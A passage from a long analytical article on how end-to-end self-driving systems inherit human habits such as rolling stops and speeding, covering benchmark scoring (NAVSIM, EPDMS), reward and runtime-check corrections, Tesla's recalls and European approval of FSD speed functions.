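Using separate standards seems more sensible. Automatic checks can enforce clear rules, such as stopping at a sign when nothing prevents it, and people can grade situations that require judgement. Li Auto partly separates the two in its software. It trains a second model, which interprets images and text, on driving regulations, driving-test material and teaching videos, and the main driving network uses its output in complex scenes. But the second model may have little effect at an empty junction with a stop sign, because that is not a complex scene.

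Li Auto has also become more sceptical of imitation. According to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* (2025), in July 2025 the company still wanted data from seasoned drivers but had concluded that imitation learning has limits, however good the drivers are.

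## Correcting the imitated policy with rewards and rules

Even after careful curation, a cloned policy still copies people. A developer can train it to aim for something other than the human's path, or check each plan against written rules before the car acts. Both approaches can remove a habit that nearly all drivers share, because they don't need examples from drivers without it. But they work only for rules that someone has included, and many training methods deliberately keep the policy close to human driving.

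| Method | Inputs | Objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring candidate paths | Sensor data and a fixed menu of paths, with simulated rule scores during training | Predict how well each path would do on each rule | The path with the best combined score |
| Preference training | An existing policy and pairs of paths, one preferred and one rejected | Make the preferred path more likely relative to the rejected one | A policy with adjusted probabilities |
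| Reinforcement learning | A policy, a simulator and a reward | Earn as much reward as possible | A policy with adjusted probabilities |
| Runtime check | The policy's plan and what the car has detected | Make the plan comply with written rules, without any training | The same plan, a corrected plan or a fallback |

Researchers have combined imitation with penalties since at least 2018. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that 30 million examples were not enough for plain behaviour cloning to handle complex driving. They altered the recorded driving so that the car collided with things or left the road, then added penalties for those events.

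### NAVSIM and its two scores

Researchers often test these methods on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. The policy receives sensor data, the car's speed and recent motion, and a command to go left, straight or right. It outputs a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator drives a virtual car along that path. The policy cannot revise the path along the way.

The original version of NAVSIM replays the surrounding traffic as recorded. Its score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

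$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area. The other terms are progress along the route ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). Their combined score is multiplied by $NC$ and $DAC$, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. *Driving on Registers* (2026) includes a comparison showing that PDMS has no traffic-light term and gives driving direction a weight of zero. A policy could therefore turn left against a red light and get a perfect score, provided it didn't come close to hitting anyone.

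Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced version 2, in which other vehicles react to the car. It adds a second stage with computer-generated views from positions near the end of the original plan, to test whether the policy recovers from its errors. The extended score, EPDMS, includes more rules:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

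$DDC$ penalises driving the wrong way, and $TLC$ penalises running a traffic light. $LK$ measures lane keeping. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that the benchmark switches $LK$ off at intersections because lane markings on the map may be unreliable there. $HC$ and $EC$ measure comfort, and $EC$ penalises plans that change abruptly from one moment to the next.

Neither PDMS nor EPDMS measures compliance with stop signs or speed limits, and their progress term favours a rolling stop. Suppose two plans for an empty junction are equally safe and comfortable, but the rolling stop gets 1.0 for progress and the full stop gets 0.6. The rolling stop then scores 1.0 overall on both measures, while the full stop scores 0.83 on PDMS and 0.88 on EPDMS.

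Cao and colleagues compared a reduced form of EPDMS with full closed-loop simulation for 83 planners and found good agreement ($R^2 = 0.8$). They left traffic lights and lane keeping out of the comparison, though, and do not claim that the score predicts how real cars will drive.

### What the human filter hides

Before calculating EPDMS, the benchmark compares each sub-score $m$ with the recorded driver's:

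$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{policy}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the human driver ran a red light in a clip, the policy gets the full traffic-light score for that clip whether or not it stops. Cao and colleagues added this filter because some labels are wrong and some violations are sensible, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. They also warn that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

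Suppose NAVSIM added a stop-sign test and applied the filter to it. If drivers stopped fully on 0.5% of approaches, as Tesla's figure may mean, the filter would cancel the test in the 99.5% of clips where the human driver didn't stop fully. A policy that rolled through every sign would then score 99.5 out of 100. If drivers stopped fully 24% of the time, as reporters counted in Connecticut, the same policy would still score 76. The filter works reasonably well for rare exceptions, but it would mostly hide a habit that most drivers share.

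According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter covers eight of the nine sub-scores and applies only to the real scenes, not the computer-generated ones. Researchers have also used different versions of it, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates EPDMS results computed before and after a correction to the official software.

In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that drove straight ahead with no information about other road users. In one software set-up, it scored 79.6, while a replay of the human driving scored 74.0. This happened because unstable arithmetic in the simulator sent virtual cars kilometres off the road. The human's path went through the same calculation, so the human also appeared to leave the road, and the filter cancelled the policy's failures. More than 99.9%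 of the policy's road, direction and lane-keeping results changed from fail to pass.

When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation for both the human and the blind policy, the human scored 88.9 and the policy 13.3. Fixing the arithmetic on a smaller set of scenes also restored a sensible ranking with the filter still on, so the filter alone did not cause the problem. They tested only one configuration and could not determine how many published results the fault had affected. They also argue convincingly for keeping some forgiveness, because without it even human driving can score zero in busy scenes.

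### Scoring candidate paths

In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) grouped 700,000 recorded human paths into up to 8,192 typical ones. Before training, they used the true positions of roads and vehicles to simulate each typical path in every training scene, and recorded how it did on each rule. The network then learned to predict these results from camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data alone. It also learned to predict how closely each path matched the human's.

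When driving, the network chooses the path with the best weighted combination of these predictions. The best weights found in a search were 0.01 to 0.1 for imitation, 0.1 to 1 each for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and 1 to 10 for a combined term covering progress, time to collision and comfort.

With weights like these, a copied habit is fairly easy to overrule. Suppose the network rates a roll 199 times as human-like as a full stop, which corresponds to 0.5% full stops. At an imitation weight of 0.05, this favours the roll by $0.05 \times \ln 199 \approx 0.26$. The progress term is a bigger obstacle than the habit. In the earlier example, where a full stop gets 0.6 for progress, it favours the roll by another 0.91 at a weight of 5. Suppose we also add a stop-sign term with a weight of 0.5, and the network gives the full stop a 95% chance of complying and the roll 5%. This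 term favours the full stop by about 1.47, slightly more than the roll's combined advantage of 1.17.

Hydra-MDP has no term for stop signs. It also ignores driving direction, which Li, Wang and colleagues dropped because of a problem in the benchmark's software. A comparable network trained only to imitate scored 80.9 on PDMS. Adding rule scores raised this to 83.0, and tuning the weights and adding a finer measure of progress raised it to 86.5. These results are good evidence that rule scores improve the behaviour they measure, but not evidence about stop signs, which were in neither the training nor the test.

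### Training on preferred and rejected paths

Shang and colleagues start with a policy that assigns a probability to each path on a menu. They first train it towards a target that combines closeness to the human's path with PDMS. The policy then proposes several paths for each scene. The training program takes the one with the best combined score as the preferred path, and looks for a rejected path that is close to the human's but has a low PDMS. Each update makes the preferred path more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the policy.

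DriveDPO reached a PDMS of 90.0. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 88.8 for the same system before the preference stage, which therefore added 1.2 points.

The method could work very well for correcting inherited habits, because it searches for paths that resemble human driving but score badly. But with PDMS as the score, a rolling stop at an empty junction would count as a good path and never be the rejected one. A developer would need to replace PDMS with a score that gives a rolling stop zero. The policy would also have to propose a full stop at least occasionally, or there would be no lawful path to use as the preferred one.

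### Reinforcement learning

A developer using reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a reward function that scores what happens in it. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an early large-scale example from Waymo, combined reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning. The simulated car drove in 10-second segments of real traffic, which made the training closed-loop. The reward penalised the car only for coming within a metre of another vehicle and for getting too close to the edge of the road or leaving it.

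The researchers left everything else to imitation because writing a complete reward for good driving is hard. They intended the policy to mimic people in familiar situations and to rely on the reward mainly in unfamiliar ones. A stop sign at an empty junction is a familiar situation, so this design would preserve the habit of rolling through it. The published reduction of more than 38% in failures counts only collisions and departures from the road, so it does not measure whether the car stops at signs.

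Many newer systems use group-relative reinforcement learning. The policy proposes a group of $G$ plans for the same scene, and the simulator gives each plan a reward $r_i$. Training then compares each plan with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The method makes plans with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much the probabilities can change in each round.

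Suppose a group contains four plans at an empty stop sign. Three roll through and one stops, with EPDMS values of 1.0 and 0.88 respectively, as in the earlier example. Each roll gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the stop gets −1.73, so training makes full stops even rarer. Dividing by the standard deviation makes even a small difference in progress count heavily when nothing else separates the plans. If the reward instead gave zero to any roll, the signs would reverse and the full stop would get +1.73.

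Training can also fail when no plan in the group comes to a full stop. If a policy makes a full stop 0.5% of the time and proposes 15 plans at random, only about 7% of groups contain one. In the other 93%, even a perfect stop-sign rule scores every plan zero, so the policy learns nothing from the scores. If the policy makes a full stop 24% of the time, about 98% of groups contain at least one.

#### PaIR-Drive

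Lian and colleagues, at Tongji University, Nanyang Technological University and the carmaker Chery, designed PaIR-Drive to explore more systematically. One part of the system learns to copy human paths. A separate part generates alternatives to a human path by steering left or right, speeding up or slowing down at successive moments. The NAVSIM simulator scores these alternatives, and group-relative training favours those with higher scores. When the car drives, it has no human path to start from, so it starts from the path produced by the first part. Another network then predicts the reward of each alternative and chooses one.

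The paper shows two examples of bad driving in the NAVSIM recordings. In Singapore, a driver goes the wrong way in the opposite lane, and in Las Vegas, a driver turns left against a traffic signal. These are direct evidence that a widely used training set contains serious violations, though two examples are too few to show how common they are.

To test whether PaIR-Drive could correct such driving, Lian and colleagues selected clips in which the human's EPDMS was below 80. They gave the system the human's path and let it change that path. The table shows the average scores.

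| Score on the selected clips | Human path | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EPDMS | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Driving direction | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| Lane keeping | 46.2 | 66.5 |
| Progress | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| Time to collision | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| History comfort | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Extended comfort | 56.6 | 49.3 |

Both paths scored 100 for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area. Lane keeping improved the most. The system also removed about a quarter of the traffic-light violations, but 22.5% of the refined paths still broke the rule. Lian and colleagues list safety, the drivable area, efficiency and comfort as parts of the reward but don't specifically mention traffic lights, so part of that improvement may be a side effect of other changes to the path.

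These results are simulated, and the selection of clips makes large gains easier because a path with a very low score has more room to improve than to get worse. Some low scores may also come from wrong labels. Across the whole test set, refinement raised the human's EPDMS by only 1.6 points, from 90.3 to 91.9. Lian and colleagues did not compare refinement with small random changes to the human path, which would have shown how much of the gain came from learning.

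The human filter, which forgives the human driver's violations, would have hidden most of the problem. With the filter on, a driver who runs a light gets full marks for traffic lights, so the human average of 70.4 for traffic lights must be unfiltered. The overall score of 50.0 also seems to be unfiltered. Judging by the other sub-scores, the filter would raise it to between 85 and 90, and many of these clips would no longer have counted as bad driving.

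A car can't start from the path a human is about to take, so the results with cloned policies are more relevant to real driving. PaIR-Drive raised EPDMS from 79.7 to 86.6 for one such policy, Transfuser, and from 84.3 to 87.9 for another, DiffusionDrive. Traffic-light compliance was already 99.8 for both and rose to 100. Extended comfort fell sharply, from 87.6 to 74.0 for DiffusionDrive. Lian and colleagues reported EPDMS on this test set without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage because small differences in software can change the results.

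### Training without human demonstrations

In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without using the human's path as a target. For each recorded scene, they calculated the EPDMS of all 16,384 paths on a menu and used the scores to adjust each path's probability. Scoring the whole menu ensures that training considers a lawful path even if the policy would almost never choose it. They also switched off the human filter during training, so a path that ran a red light scored zero even if the recorded driver had run it too.

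Some human influence remained, because the menu came from grouping recorded human paths. This probably matters little for stop signs. Drivers stop at red lights and in queues, so the menu should include full stops, although few of them may match the distance to a particular stop line.

On a set of difficult scenes, ZTRS, which was trained without human demonstrations, scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for a similar system trained with them. On ordinary scenes, the system trained with demonstrations scored slightly higher, at 86.2 against 85.3. Traffic-light compliance on ordinary scenes was nearly the same with demonstrations (99.9) and without them (99.8), which fits the expectation that a policy choosing the most likely action rarely copies an occasional lapse. The driving-direction score rose from 98.9 with demonstrations to 99.8 without them. The filter appears to have been on during testing,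 so these figures may exclude some violations.

A policy trained without human demonstrations cannot copy a bad habit from them, but it can still break the same rule. Like the self-play policy of Sisask and colleagues, ZTRS gets no penalty for rolling through a stop sign and gains progress by doing so. Human demonstrations may even help when the reward omits a rule, since at least some drivers obey it.

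### How staying close to human driving preserves habits

Reward alone can produce strange driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a policy trained without demonstrations swerved more and accelerated abruptly. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that policy and $\beta$ is the strength of a standard penalty, the best policy under both the reward and the penalty is

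$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

When rolling and stopping earn the same reward, the policy keeps exactly the human mix. To raise full stops from 0.5% to 95%, the reward for stopping has to exceed the reward for rolling by $\beta \ln 3{,}781$, or about $8.2\beta$. Starting from 24%, the difference has to be about $4.1\beta$. If rewards range from 0 to 1, as in EPDMS, $\beta$ must be no more than about 0.12 to reach 95% from Tesla's 0.5%. A developer could therefore add a correct stop-sign rule and still get a car that usually rolls, because the penalty for departing from the human policy is too strong.

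*Imitation Is Not Enough* uses a different penalty, the behaviour-cloning objective weighted by $\lambda$. In a simplified choice between stopping and rolling, the reward for stopping must exceed the reward for rolling by about $2\lambda$ to raise full stops from 0.5% to 50%, and by about $20\lambda$ to reach 95%. The required difference rises steeply because behaviour cloning's log penalty is large when the policy gives common actions a very low probability.

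PaIR-Drive compares each version of the policy with the previous one rather than with a fixed copy of human driving. This keeps each change small but lets the changes add up, so an inherited habit could gradually disappear, depending on the reward.

A more precise approach, which none of the methods described here takes, would keep the penalty for departing from human driving in steering, gaps and comfort, but remove it where a clear rule applies. At a stop sign, for example, the penalty could ignore the car's speed near the line but still discourage sudden braking.

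### Exceptions and loopholes

A reward that makes no exception for justified violations, such as those in *DriveJudge*, may teach a car to wait indefinitely behind a parked van because passing it means crossing a line. The human filter excuses whatever the recorded driver did, but a developer could write narrower exceptions. For example, a car could be allowed to cross a line when something blocks its lane and the opposite lane is clear, but not to make a rolling stop just because a junction is empty. Such exceptions take more work to write, and developers would still need to deal with faulty labels separately.

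Some rules also depend on what happened earlier. A car may lawfully drive past a stop sign only if it has already stopped, whatever its current speed. A four-second plan can begin after the stop or end before the car reaches the line, so the reward function would need a record of whether the car has already stopped, as well as the plan itself.

A poorly written reward can also lead to unwanted behaviour. If it gave credit for any moment of zero speed within 20 metres of the sign, a policy could stop well short of the line and then roll across without being able to see the crossing road. If it penalised only the speed at the line, the car could stop a metre too late. These examples are hypothetical, but an experiment with ZTRS shows how reward terms can conflict. Trained on the safety terms alone, it scored 98.6 for avoiding collisions but only 63.3 for progress. Adding rewards for progress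 and comfort raised progress to 84.1 and lowered the collision score to 97.8.

Testing a policy in a different simulator can reveal that it merely exploits its training score. ZTRS did better than its imitation-trained counterpart in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator it had not trained in. Li, Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that ZTRS had learned more than how to raise its open-loop score. That is reasonable for collisions and road departures, which HUGSIM measures. But HUGSIM's score does not include traffic lights or stop signs, so a policy could ignore them in both tests and still do well.

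### Checking the plan before the car acts

A runtime check compares the policy's plan with written rules while the car is driving. For a stop sign, it could work like this:

1. Perception or a map reports a stop sign and the position of the line.
2. The program checks its record to see whether the car has already stopped there.
3. If it hasn't, the program checks whether the plan brings the speed to zero before the line.
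4. If the plan doesn't, the program replaces its speeds with a gentle braking curve and leaves the steering unchanged.

The check does not depend on the training footage, so it works equally well whether 0.5% or 60% of drivers stop. A developer can also change it without retraining the network. Its main weakness is that it relies on perception. If the car doesn't detect the sign, the check never starts, so it can correct an inherited habit but not every driving failure.

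In the one direct measurement here, Li, Wang and colleagues used detected surroundings to choose among an imitation policy's paths, which raised its PDMS only from 79.7 to 79.9. The drivable-area score rose from 88.8 to 89.1, while the collision score fell slightly. They argue that perception errors limit this approach. But judging where a complicated road edge lies is harder than checking the car's own speed at a known line, so this result probably understates how well a stop-sign check would work.

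After a forced full stop, the policy may not have learned when to set off again if the training footage contains few cars standing at an empty junction. It might hesitate, or the copycat problem might keep it stationary. Training the policy with the check switched on would expose it to that situation. Reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator suits this training better than scoring single four-second plans.

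*Imitation Is Not Enough* says its method is compatible with rule-based fallback layers but does not test one. NVIDIA's guardrail in the Mercedes-Benz CLA is a commercial example. Researchers at Waymo and NVIDIA wrote several of the studies of rewards, but those studies do not show how either company trains the software in its cars.

A runtime check also makes the developer's intentions unusually explicit, because the developer has to decide whether 1 mph counts as stopped, how far over the speed limit a plan may go, and whether the driver can change either number.

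## Rolling stops and speeding as deliberate design choices

In October 2020, almost three years before Musk's drive through Palo Alto, Tesla released software designed to roll through stop signs. Its engineers had specified when the car could do this and how fast it could go, so the violation can be explained without studying training footage. Speeding is harder to classify because it can result from imitation, a misread sign or a faster mode that the driver selected.

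### The rolling-stop feature

Tesla sent the feature to a small group of customers who were testing FSD Beta, as it then called the system. It applied only at all-way stops, where every road into the junction has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions:

1. The driver had enabled the feature in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
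3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car was supposed to stop completely. The 5.6 mph limit is almost exactly 2.5 metres per second, so an engineer probably picked a round number in metric units.

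These conditions differ from human habits in ways an observer could check. Tesla's rule required good visibility, but people tend to roll over the line where a hedge hides the crossing road. People also roll through junctions where only the side road has a stop sign, and they do so without a fixed maximum speed of 5.6 mph. A car that follows the written rule should therefore stop fully at a blind junction, but one that copies people may roll through.

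Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop feature, and decided the next day to recall 53,822 cars. A software update began switching the feature off in early February. Tesla described the decision as voluntary and knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature. The lack of known crashes is only mildly reassuring, because the report doesn't give the number of rolling stops, and supervising drivers could brake.

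A US recall can cover a design choice as well as a malfunction. Tesla's rolling-stop feature worked as designed, yet the company had to tell owners that their cars had a safety "defect". Its letter to them, *Important Safety Recall*, says that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of collision.

Tesla switched off the feature, but the footage it later used to train version 12 still contained rolling stops. The network could therefore learn them by imitation, as it apparently did before the Palo Alto drive.

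### The 2023 recall

A year after the first recall, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) lists the faults that NHTSA described. The cars could fail to stop completely at stop signs, go straight from a turn-only lane, or enter a junction on a yellow light without proper caution. They could also "respond insufficiently" when the speed limit changed, or fail to account adequately for drivers' adjustments that took the car over the limit.

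These faults probably had several causes. A slow response to a new speed limit looks like a driving failure. The problem with drivers' adjustments involves a deliberate setting, since Tesla let drivers raise the speed above the limit. The stop-sign fault is harder to explain. Tesla had already disabled its rolling-stop feature, and the recall predates version 12, so neither that feature nor end-to-end imitation is a likely cause.

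NHTSA found the problems in its own tests and asked Tesla on 25 January 2023 to issue a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla had received 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no deaths or injuries from the problems. NHTSA said the problems occurred in rare circumstances but treated "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws" as an unreasonable safety risk in itself.

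Tesla's remedy was again a software update. Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher he doubted that an update could fix everything, because a system that relies only on cameras can miss things. His objection is reasonable when the problem is misperception, but it has little bearing on a speed setting, which a developer can change quickly.

### How FSD sets its speed

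FSD detects speed limits with its cameras and map data. In the United States it can exceed them, and the driver chooses among modes named Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). Just Auto says the modes range from driving under the limit to exceeding it most aggressively.

The modes are deliberate settings, but the driving within them may still be copied from people. Tesla could give the network the mode's name as an extra input and train it on clips of people driving in that style, so Mad Max would imitate fast drivers by design. Alternatively, Tesla could apply a speed target to a single policy after training. Its public descriptions don't show which method it uses. The method affects how easily the behaviour can be corrected, because an engineer can lower a speed target directly, but a copied style may also include close following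 and abrupt lane changes.

According to the Chinese news report *自动驾驶可以超速？* (周, 2026), Tesla's manual tells drivers not to rely entirely on the system to determine the speed limit and to drive at a safe speed for the traffic and the road. This advice makes sense when the system misreads a sign, but it is less helpful to a driver who has selected Mad Max, because the car then exceeds the limit by design.

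The European version has two functions instead of the American modes. Speed Offset lets the driver preset a percentage above the detected limit, originally up to 50%. Contextual Max Speed lets the system itself raise the maximum to suit the surrounding traffic, so the software decides when to exceed the detected limit and the driver has to notice and object.

The offset sets a maximum speed, but according to Finland's transport agency (Traficom, 2026), the car keeps adapting to the situation rather than holding that speed as ordinary cruise control would. On Finnish motorways, the car could not exceed 120 km/h whatever the setting. Elsewhere, the 50% offset allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

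### Exemption Request 5 and Study 8

UN Regulation 171 sets European requirements for systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. In its dossier for regulators, Tesla asked for five exemptions from the regulation. Exemption Request 5 would allow FSD to adjust its maximum speed to surrounding traffic, even above the detected speed limit.

Tesla's main supporting evidence is Study 8, an analysis of 708 randomly selected samples from its European engineering fleet. Tesla excluded samples in which either its car or the median surrounding traffic was moving at less than 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 668 of these (98%), the car travelled at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles going the same way. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

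Tesla's summary of the same study gives a slightly different result, that the car stayed at or below the speed of the fastest vehicle in 99.9% of cases. One exception among 708 samples would give 99.9% after rounding. If that exception was one of the 28 low-speed samples, both statements could be correct.

A sample qualified only if the Tesla was already exceeding the detected limit, the contextual function had raised its maximum speed, and at least one other vehicle was detected ahead or behind. The 680 samples therefore cannot show how often FSD speeds, or whether it speeds when there is no traffic to match.

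The comparison with other vehicles is also easier to pass than it sounds. A Tesla stuck behind another car cannot go faster than that car for long. If the Tesla leads a single-file queue, the drivers behind have to match its speed, so its speed is the median however fast it is going. If only one other vehicle is nearby, the median and the fastest speed are the same. Still, the result is some evidence that the function doesn't make the car weave past everyone else.

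Tesla's study can't support its conclusion that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination", because Tesla did not compare the detected limits with the posted ones. If the system read a 50 km/h sign correctly and the traffic was doing 60, the sample would count as a success, just as it would if the system had misread the sign. Sorting the samples by whether the detected limit was right would separate error correction from ordinary speeding. Tesla would also need to report how far over the limit the car went, which its published results leave out.

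### What European regulators allowed

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs itself and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. The approval included the contextual speed function, which Traficom notes deviates from current legislation. It also let drivers set the 50% offset.

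Five days after the approval, Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote in an email that he was "quite surprised" that Tesla allowed FSD to speed, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Another Swedish body, the Transport Administration, advised voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed limits. In September the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, called for both speed functions to be removed, arguing in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that they were unlawful. A Belgian test also found the system speeding, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026).

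In October, *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon* (Herger, 2026) reported that Germany's transport ministry would accept, as a compromise, a speed margin of up to 10% if the supervising driver set it manually and Tesla changed the product's name. On 3 November, RDW approved similar changes, which Tesla had requested, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

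Under the new rules, the driver can set a speed offset of at most 10%, and it resets to zero every time the car starts. Other speed-related functions are off by default, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). That presumably includes the contextual function, so RDW appears to have kept the exemption, but only for drivers who switch the function on. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

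The changes apply to cars with Tesla's HW4 computer. Ten EU countries had accepted the system by early November, and Finland joined them on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), and approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. If they reject it, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it end too, as 周 reports. If they accept it, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Manufacturers other than Tesla could then use the same exemption, which helps explain why, in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC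 asked the Commission in April for an open process.

A 10% margin allows a car to go only 3 km/h over the limit in a 30 km/h zone. On a 65 mph American freeway it would allow 6.5 mph, which is more than the typical American driver's excess. Where most drivers speed by a few miles per hour, a car could stay within such a margin and still speed as they do.

### The case for matching traffic

Carmakers argued for flexibility on speed before Tesla applied. At a UN meeting in September 2023, their international association, OICA, wanted to let drivers decide on speed. Its reasons included traffic flow, misdetected limits, ambiguous situations and shortcomings in road infrastructure, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Tesla told Traficom that a car travelling strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers exceed it.

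The argument has some merit. If a car's camera reads a 30 km/h sign meant for a parallel side road and the car brakes to 30 on the main road, it endangers the people behind it. Drivers also expect others to travel at roughly their own speed. They are more likely to overtake a slower car, which on a two-lane road puts people in the path of oncoming traffic. Similarly, a driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may hit it if it stops.

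Misread signs justify a narrower exception than the one Tesla requested. A developer could let the car exceed a detected limit only when the map and the cameras disagree, or when the detected limit is implausible for the road. This would handle misread signs without letting the car exceed a limit it has read correctly. The argument that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions is also weaker than it sounds. In the Connecticut count, about a quarter of drivers stopped fully, so a driver following another car to a stop sign has good reason to expect that the car ahead may stop fully.

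Supporters of matching the speed of traffic often rely, directly or indirectly, on David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). Solomon compared the speeds of cars in crashes with the speeds of ordinary traffic on American rural highways. The crash rate was lowest near the average speed and rose for both slower and faster cars, forming a U-shaped curve. If driving slower or faster than average caused the higher crash rate, a car that kept to the speed limit while everyone else was speeding would be more likely to crash.

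#### Why Solomon's curve is weak evidence

One of the two main problems critics have found with the slow side of the curve is that it includes turning cars. A car struck from behind as it slows to turn into a driveway counts as a slow car, although turning made it both slow and vulnerable. When American researchers left out turning vehicles around 1970, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared.

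The second problem is that Solomon measured the speeds of ordinary traffic but took crash speeds from accident reports, in which police and drivers had estimated them. Random errors in the estimates can produce a U-shape even if speed has no effect on risk. Suppose ordinary speeds have a standard deviation of 6 mph, crashed cars were really travelling at the same mix of speeds, and the estimates add errors with a standard deviation of 4 mph. The estimated crash speeds then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6^2 + 4^2} \approx 7.2$ mph. Dividing the distribution of estimated crash speeds by that of ordinary speeds makes crashes appear almost twice as common at 12 mph above or below the average as at the average, and four times as common at 18 mph. These numbers are illustrative, but the error works in this direction whenever crash speeds are measured less accurately than ordinary ones.

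*Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, University of Adelaide, 1997) avoided much of this by reconstructing the speeds of crashed cars and comparing them with those of other cars at the same places. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of an injury-causing crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. Cars travelling below 60 km/h had no significantly higher risk. The study is better evidence than Solomon's about city streets, but it provides little evidence about slow cars on motorways.

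#### Does a lawful car increase speed variation?

Even if differences in speed do cause crashes, a car that obeys the limit need not add to them. Suppose a share $f$ of cars drive exactly at the limit, while the rest average $d$ over it with a standard deviation of $s$. The average excess and the variance of all speeds are

$$\text{average} = (1-f)\,d, \qquad \text{variance} = (1-f)\,s^2 + f(1-f)\,d^2$$

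When $f$ is zero, the variance is $s^2$. Adding the first few lawful cars reduces it if $s$, the standard deviation of human speeds, is larger than $d$, the amount by which the average driver exceeds the limit. NHTSA's freeway figures suggest that this is usually true in the United States. A bell curve fitted to its percentages has an average of about 4 mph over the limit and a standard deviation of about 7.7 mph. The table shows the effect of making one car in five automated.

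| Automated cars | Average over the limit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 mph | 7.7 mph |
| 20%, all matching the average | 4.0 mph | 6.9 mph |
| 20%, all obeying the limit | 3.2 mph | 7.1 mph |

Both policies make traffic speeds more uniform, and matching beats obeying the limit by only 0.2 mph. Obeying the limit also lowers the average speed. The calculation combines many roads, however. Speeds on a single road at one moment vary less, and there the comparison is less favourable to lawful cars. The calculation also assumes that other drivers don't change their speed, but in practice some would slow down behind a lawful car and others would overtake it.

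Matching traffic makes more sense where nearly everyone is driving at about the same speed, well above the limit, such as on a motorway with an outdated temporary restriction. There, $d$ is large and $s$ is small, and a lone car obeying the limit stands out. It would be better for road authorities to remove the restriction, but an individual car can't do that.

### The case for obeying the limit

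The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, and a faster car travels farther before it starts braking. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the distance a car travelling at 50 km/h needs to stop, which is about 28 metres with a one-second reaction time and firm braking at 7 m/s². The next table shows what happens at the same distance at the new European maximum and at the old one.

| Offset | Speed | Energy compared with 50 km/h | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
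|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 km/h | Same | 0 km/h |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 21% more | 28 km/h |
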